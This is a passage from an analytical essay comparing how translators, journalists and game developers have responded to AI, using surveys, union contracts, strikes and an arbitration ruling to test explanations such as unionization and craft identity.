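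General hostility to AI does not reliably indicate public sympathy for the workers it affects. Luccioni and LaCroix describe the public mood as a moral panic, sociologists' term for alarm out of proportion to the harm, and cite polls in which most Americans opposed building more data centers. Someone who objects to a data center's water use may not care whether a person or a machine draws book covers.

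### Identity, income or the campaign itself

A skeptic could argue that mobilization produces craft identity, because campaigns teach people to describe a dispute over jobs as a defense of culture. The musicians' union ran a similar campaign when recorded soundtracks replaced live players in movie theaters. According to a podcast from the think tank EIG (2026), the union created a front group, the Music Defense League, which ran advertisements against "canned music" with drawings of robots taking musicians' jobs. The musicians may well have believed the message, but the union paid for it because its members were losing work.

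The timing of the illustrators' protest counts against this objection, because the ArtStation protest came early and had no union backing. One fan artist in the queer artists' study compared AI training to "tracing," or copying another artist's drawing without permission, which was already taboo among fan artists. Strong feelings about copying therefore came before the campaign. The campaign could still have strengthened them by the time Jiang and colleagues surveyed artists, after almost three years of protest.

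Another objection is that workers invoke craft because it sounds more respectable than defending their income or power. The Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarizing a 2026 paper by Zoë Cullen, Danielle Li and Shengwu Li, notes that resistance can arise whenever AI shifts knowledge, bargaining power or control over the work. An advertising planner told Jia and colleagues about a similar concern, and avoided sharing expertise with ChatGPT in case it made the job obsolete. The planner was trying to protect a livelihood, regardless of any attachment to advertising.

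The 29 percent figure in Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) is weak evidence for any motive, including the smaller paychecks that the headline suggests may explain the resistance. It comes from a survey by Workplace Intelligence and Writer, which sells AI software to companies. The survey counts using unauthorized AI tools as sabotage, though employees who do so are hardly resisting AI.

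Researchers could separate craft from income by asking illustrators how much a job correcting AI images would have to pay for them to choose it over an $80,000 job drawing by hand. An illustrator who answered $100,000 would be valuing the drawing at $20,000 a year. If protesters asked for no more than other illustrators with the same earnings, craft identity would be a poor explanation of protest. To rule out the possibility that the campaign itself had raised protesters' figures, researchers would have to ask before a protest began and then see who joined.

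The closest thing to a test of whether people mobilize for reasons other than pay comes from volunteers. Stack Overflow's moderators, who struck in 2023, had no wages to protect, and neither did many of the open-source contributors who banned AI-written code. They acted over the quality of the work and their control of it, even though programmers supposedly cared less about craft.

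## Translators, journalists and game developers as a test

Screenwriters, voice actors, illustrators, musicians and programmers are well known for how they responded to AI, so they may not be typical. An explanation can also fit five cases by luck. Translators, journalists and game developers offer a check because they combine the same conditions differently. Translators have lost a great deal of work and care about their craft, but many are freelancers. Journalists at many large American news organizations have unions. Game developers include programmers and artists who work in the same studios.

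It is easy to bend a prediction after the event, so those in the table follow closely from how each explanation is worded.

| Explanation | Translators | Journalists | Game developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor market structure | Protest | Protest | Protest |
| Unionization | Quiet | Protest | Only unionized staff act |
| Existing licensing | Literary translators protest, others stay quiet | Quiet | Quiet |
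| Craft identity | Protest | Protest | Protest, led by artists and writers |
| Quality threat: AI is good enough | Protest | Quiet | Programmers protest first |
| Quality threat: AI is poor but cheap | Protest over routine texts | Protest | Artists protest first |

Work is scarce in all three occupations, so the labor market explanation predicts protest in each. Employers own what staff journalists and game developers produce, while literary translators often license their translations to publishers, much as illustrators license pictures. AI is good at translating common languages and writing code, but journalists and artists complain more about the quality of its output.

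### Translators: lost work and few protests

Neural machine translation spread from 2016, six years before ChatGPT. It moved much of translators' work toward post-editing, which means correcting a machine's draft, usually at a lower rate. Suppose a translator earns 10 cents a word and translates 2,500 words a day, for $250. At 5 cents a word for post-editing, the translator must correct 5,000 words a day to earn the same, and at 4 cents, 6,250. One British translator told the Chartered Institute of Linguists that an agency that had halved its post-editing rates a year earlier was asking to cut them again (Hebblethwaite, 2026, *How Are You Feeling About 2026?*).

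The Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers, illustrators and translators, surveyed its members and other authors in January 2024. Among respondents, 36 percent of translators and 26 percent of illustrators had already lost work to generative AI, according to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024). The Next Web's *4 in 10 translators are losing work to AI* (2024) reports that 43 percent of translators said AI had reduced their income and 77 percent expected it to in future. The union has 12,500 members, but only 787 people responded, and not all of them were translators or illustrators. The survey is nearly three years old, so it is better evidence of how early the losses began than of their current size.

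Books+Publishing's *A third of translators report losing work due to AI* reports that 37 percent of translators in the same survey had used generative AI in their work, compared with 12 percent of illustrators. Translators were therefore like programmers in using the tools but like illustrators in losing work to them.

Newer surveys show that translators are divided. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025. About 44 percent had mixed feelings about AI in translation, more than a quarter felt positive and just over a fifth felt negative. Many reported losing work, and 29.4 percent were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI. In the Chartered Institute's January 2026 poll, 42 percent were pessimistic about the year ahead and nearly a third were optimistic.

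These surveys probably understate the damage, because people who have already left translation rarely belong to its associations. Nearly half of the Quebec respondents who reported their years of experience had at least 21. They are likely to have loyal clients, and some may retire before conditions get much worse.

Quebec's translators mostly responded as individuals. They trained, specialized or offered new services, and less often mentioned working with other translators. Bowker and Rodrigues also cite a 2022 French survey in which 57 percent of translators individually refused post-editing work because it was dull or badly paid.

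Translators' associations have done more, though cautiously. In June 2025 the Society of Authors began a campaign to highlight the work of human translators, largely in response to its 2024 survey, according to Slator's *GenAI in Literary Translation*. PEN America's *Fairness in Publishing* credits the Authors Guild and the American Literary Translators Association with pioneering efforts to have translators treated more fairly. These campaigns come mainly from literary translators, who are the most likely to own their work. Freelancers who translate manuals and contracts have organized little over AI.

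Canada may offer a better test of unionized translators. Translators at the federal Translation Bureau, the country's main employer of translators, are unionized public employees, and the Bureau plans to cut a quarter of its workforce by 2030.

### Journalists: AI clauses and how they work

American journalists now routinely bargain over AI. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, the country's largest journalists' union, said that 57 of its 283 contracts mentioned AI (Bauder, *More complex by the day*, March 2026). By July, he told Axios, the number was between 85 and 90. If the total had not changed, the share rose from a fifth to almost a third in four months, though he may have counted differently. Most contracts still did not mention AI, partly because a union usually has to wait for a contract to expire before it can add a new subject.

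Some of the clauses are modest. The publisher Ziff Davis's contract requires a label on AI-generated content that appears alongside journalists' work, according to NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. Seattle Times management agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories, but staff picketed in September 2026 because copy editors and photographers had no such protection, according to Kaste's *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* (2026).

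Journalists at Politico showed that a contract clause could force a company to withdraw an AI tool. Their first contract, ratified in 2024, requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before management introduces AI that materially affects job duties or could lead to layoffs. It also requires human oversight of any AI used in newsgathering. That year Politico put AI summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on its homepage without human editing. It also gave premium subscribers a tool that generated 500-word policy reports without editorial review.

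The union began filing grievances in August 2024, and an arbitrator ruled in November 2025 that both tools violated the contract. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) lists uncorrected factual errors in the summaries and "glaring errors" in the reports. After further talks, the company agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

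The union called the ruling an important precedent, but an arbitrator interprets one contract and cannot bind other publishers. The ruling also rested partly on the arbitrator's view that AI "cannot yet rival" human reliability, an argument that will weaken as the tools improve. The duty to give notice and bargain does not depend on accuracy, but a company that has bargained in good faith may still be free to go ahead.

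The newspaper chain McClatchy uses the same AI tool in newsrooms with and without unions, which allows an unusually clean comparison. The tool, which runs on Claude, repackages reporters' stories for particular audiences. At the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which has no union, the repackaged stories carry the reporter's name and a note about AI assistance. At the Sacramento Bee, whose union ratified a contract with AI provisions in February 2026, reporters withhold their names and an editor's name appears instead. "We don't want it to be done in our name, literally," Ariane Lange, the Bee union's vice chair, said in CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026).

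Reporters at the Centre Daily Times may dislike the tool just as much, but they have no contract that lets them keep their names off its output. The comparison is weakened because journalists chose whether to unionize, so the Bee's staff may have been readier to fight from the start. But it holds the employer and the tool constant, which isn't possible when comparing occupations.

### Three newsroom disputes in 2026

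Dozens of union members at ProPublica, an investigative news organization, struck for a day in April 2026 while negotiating a first contract. CJR describes it as the first strike authorized at a major news organization to address AI, among other concerns. The head of the union unit said ProPublica had so far been conservative with AI, so its journalists were responding to how they expected AI to be used, as the screenwriters had. Tyson Evans, a ProPublica executive, replied that it was too soon to make guarantees in a contract lasting several years. Fast-changing technology was also why the screenwriters wanted rules before signing a three-year contract.

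Managers at the New York Times made a similar argument. The Times Guild represents nearly 1,500 staff, and AI was one of its five core demands when talks opened, according to NABET-CWA's *CWA Journalists Open Bargaining at the N.Y. Times*. The guild wants disclosure of AI use, a share of AI licensing revenue and the right for journalists to remove their bylines if someone used AI on a story without their knowledge. It also wants the contract to require human oversight of AI. The paper's published principles already require this in the newsroom, but managers wanted to stay free to change the rules.

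In April management rejected or altered most of the guild's proposals but offered not to create digital replicas of reporters without their consent. The dispute was still unresolved on September 17, when members protested over AI and health care costs outside the paper's 175th anniversary gala (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala*).

Reuters journalists came closer to a full strike. Their contract had expired in December 2025, and in November 2026 nearly 96 percent of the almost 300 people in the unit voted on whether to authorize a walkout, with 94 percent of voters in favor, according to NewsGuild's *Unionized journalists at Reuters overwhelmingly authorize strike* (2026). The union complained that management had refused to provide adequate human oversight of AI content, reasonable compensation for people who lost their jobs to AI, or a share of licensing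 profits. It also objected to pay and to managers doing union work, so this vote, like the screenwriters' in 2023, was not about AI alone. On December 7 the two sides reached a tentative contract with a 12 percent raise over three years and new AI guardrails, according to Lindsay (2026), in *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract*.

Journalists at the Times and Reuters asked for a share of AI licensing money even though their employers generally own the articles. Unlike screenwriters, they had no custom of receiving residuals. The money publishers now receive from AI companies seems to have been enough to prompt the demand.

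The Times also employs unionized programmers, whose Tech Guild belongs to the same New York local as the newsroom. In May 2026 the local filed two grievances and an unfair labor practice charge on the programmers' behalf, accusing managers of breaching their contract by using AI to monitor their performance, according to Fox News' *New York Times Guild rallies for AI protections and fair contract terms*. Both groups took action under the same employer, union and labor law, but over different issues. Reporters fought mainly over bylines, oversight and licensing money, while the programmers objected to surveillance, as Meta's employees did that spring.

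### Game developers: artists and programmers in one industry

The Game Developers Conference surveyed more than 2,300 people in the game industry in November and early December 2025. Of those surveyed, 52 percent thought generative AI was having a negative effect on the industry and about 7 percent a positive one (GDC 2026). Opinion differed little among the main creative and technical disciplines.

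| Discipline | Unfavorable view of generative AI |
|---|---|
| Visual and technical art | 64% |
| Game design and narrative | 63% |
| Game programming | 59% |

Game programmers' views were much closer to those of their artist colleagues than to those of the programmers in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 62 percent of whom viewed AI tools favorably. Part of this difference comes from the surveys asking different questions, since a programmer can like a coding assistant and still think AI is bad for games. The respondents also worked at many different companies, so the table does not control for employer. Still, a five-point gap between artists and programmers is small if attachment to craft is supposed to separate them. Their shared circumstances may matter more, including work in an industry where 28 percent of respondents had lost a job within two years.

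GDC also reported that the negative share rose from 18 percent to 30 percent to 52 percent in successive years. That rise is less certain because the organizers changed the survey and its audience so much that it avoids year-on-year comparisons, according to GamesBeat's *State of Game Industry survey sheds light on layoffs*.

Hostility to generative AI has not yet led many game workers to join unions. Among American respondents, 82 percent supported unions for game workers. Only 10 percent of respondents belonged to an industry-wide union and 2 percent to a union at their company, although 62 percent were interested in joining one.

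Quality assurance testers, who look for faults in games before release, negotiated the first AI terms at an American game studio. Testers at ZeniMax, a Microsoft subsidiary whose games include *Doom* and *Fallout*, joined the Communications Workers of America (CWA) in January 2023 and reached a tentative agreement on AI later that year. The terms announced by CODE-CWA, the union's campaign to organize technology and game workers, require ZeniMax to notify the union when AI may affect members' work and to negotiate over the effects if the union asks. They also commit the company to AI that supports workers and to six principles, including fairness and transparency.

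The principles required little new of Microsoft, because they closely match the ones it had already published for its own AI products. The duty to notify and negotiate is more useful, though it gives testers no veto. Testers ratified the full contract in 2025 after more than two years of bargaining, according to Speed Matters' *ZeniMax Workers United-CWA members ratify historic first contract*. Testers at Blizzard, another Microsoft studio, later won a contract with AI rules covering over 60 people, according to CWA District 2-13's *Nothing Stops a Blizzard*.

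Microsoft had promised to stay neutral when its game workers organized, which removed much of the risk that employees elsewhere face. In 2024 programmers, artists and designers at Bethesda Game Studios, which Microsoft owns through ZeniMax, joined CWA in a single unit. Programmers at Meta and the University of California did not organize until two years later. The Bethesda drive was about much more than AI, so it does not show that programmers joined because of AI. It does show that they will unionize alongside artists when the employer does not resist.

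### How the predictions did

| Explanation | Translators | Journalists | Game developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor market structure | Wrong | Right | Partly right |
| Unionization | Right | Right | Right |
| Existing licensing | Partly right | Wrong | Partly right |
| Craft identity | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Quality threat: AI is good enough | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Quality threat: AI is poor but cheap | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

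Some of these scores are judgment calls. Licensing gets partial credit for game developers because the testers bargained over AI, but their AI terms include no payment. The labor market explanation gets partial credit because layoffs coincided with strong support for unions, but few workers had joined one. Craft identity would score higher if hostility to AI counted as mobilization, since game artists are slightly more hostile to it than game programmers.

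Unionization is the only explanation with no wrong predictions. In games, unions also led the performers' strike of 2024–25. But the translators' case supports this explanation less than it appears to. A missing union contract cannot explain why translators took training courses while illustrators filled a website with protest images, because most illustrators have no employer to bargain with either. Both groups could belong to the same union, and translators had lost work more often than illustrators in the Society of Authors' survey.

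The difference between illustrators and translators is more likely due to timing and visibility than to illustrators being more attached to their craft, though nobody seems to have asked both groups the same questions. Image generators reached illustrators within a few months, and the pictures appeared on the site where illustrators showed their own work. Machine translation improved over several years, and many translators met it privately, when an agency sent them a machine draft and offered a lower rate.
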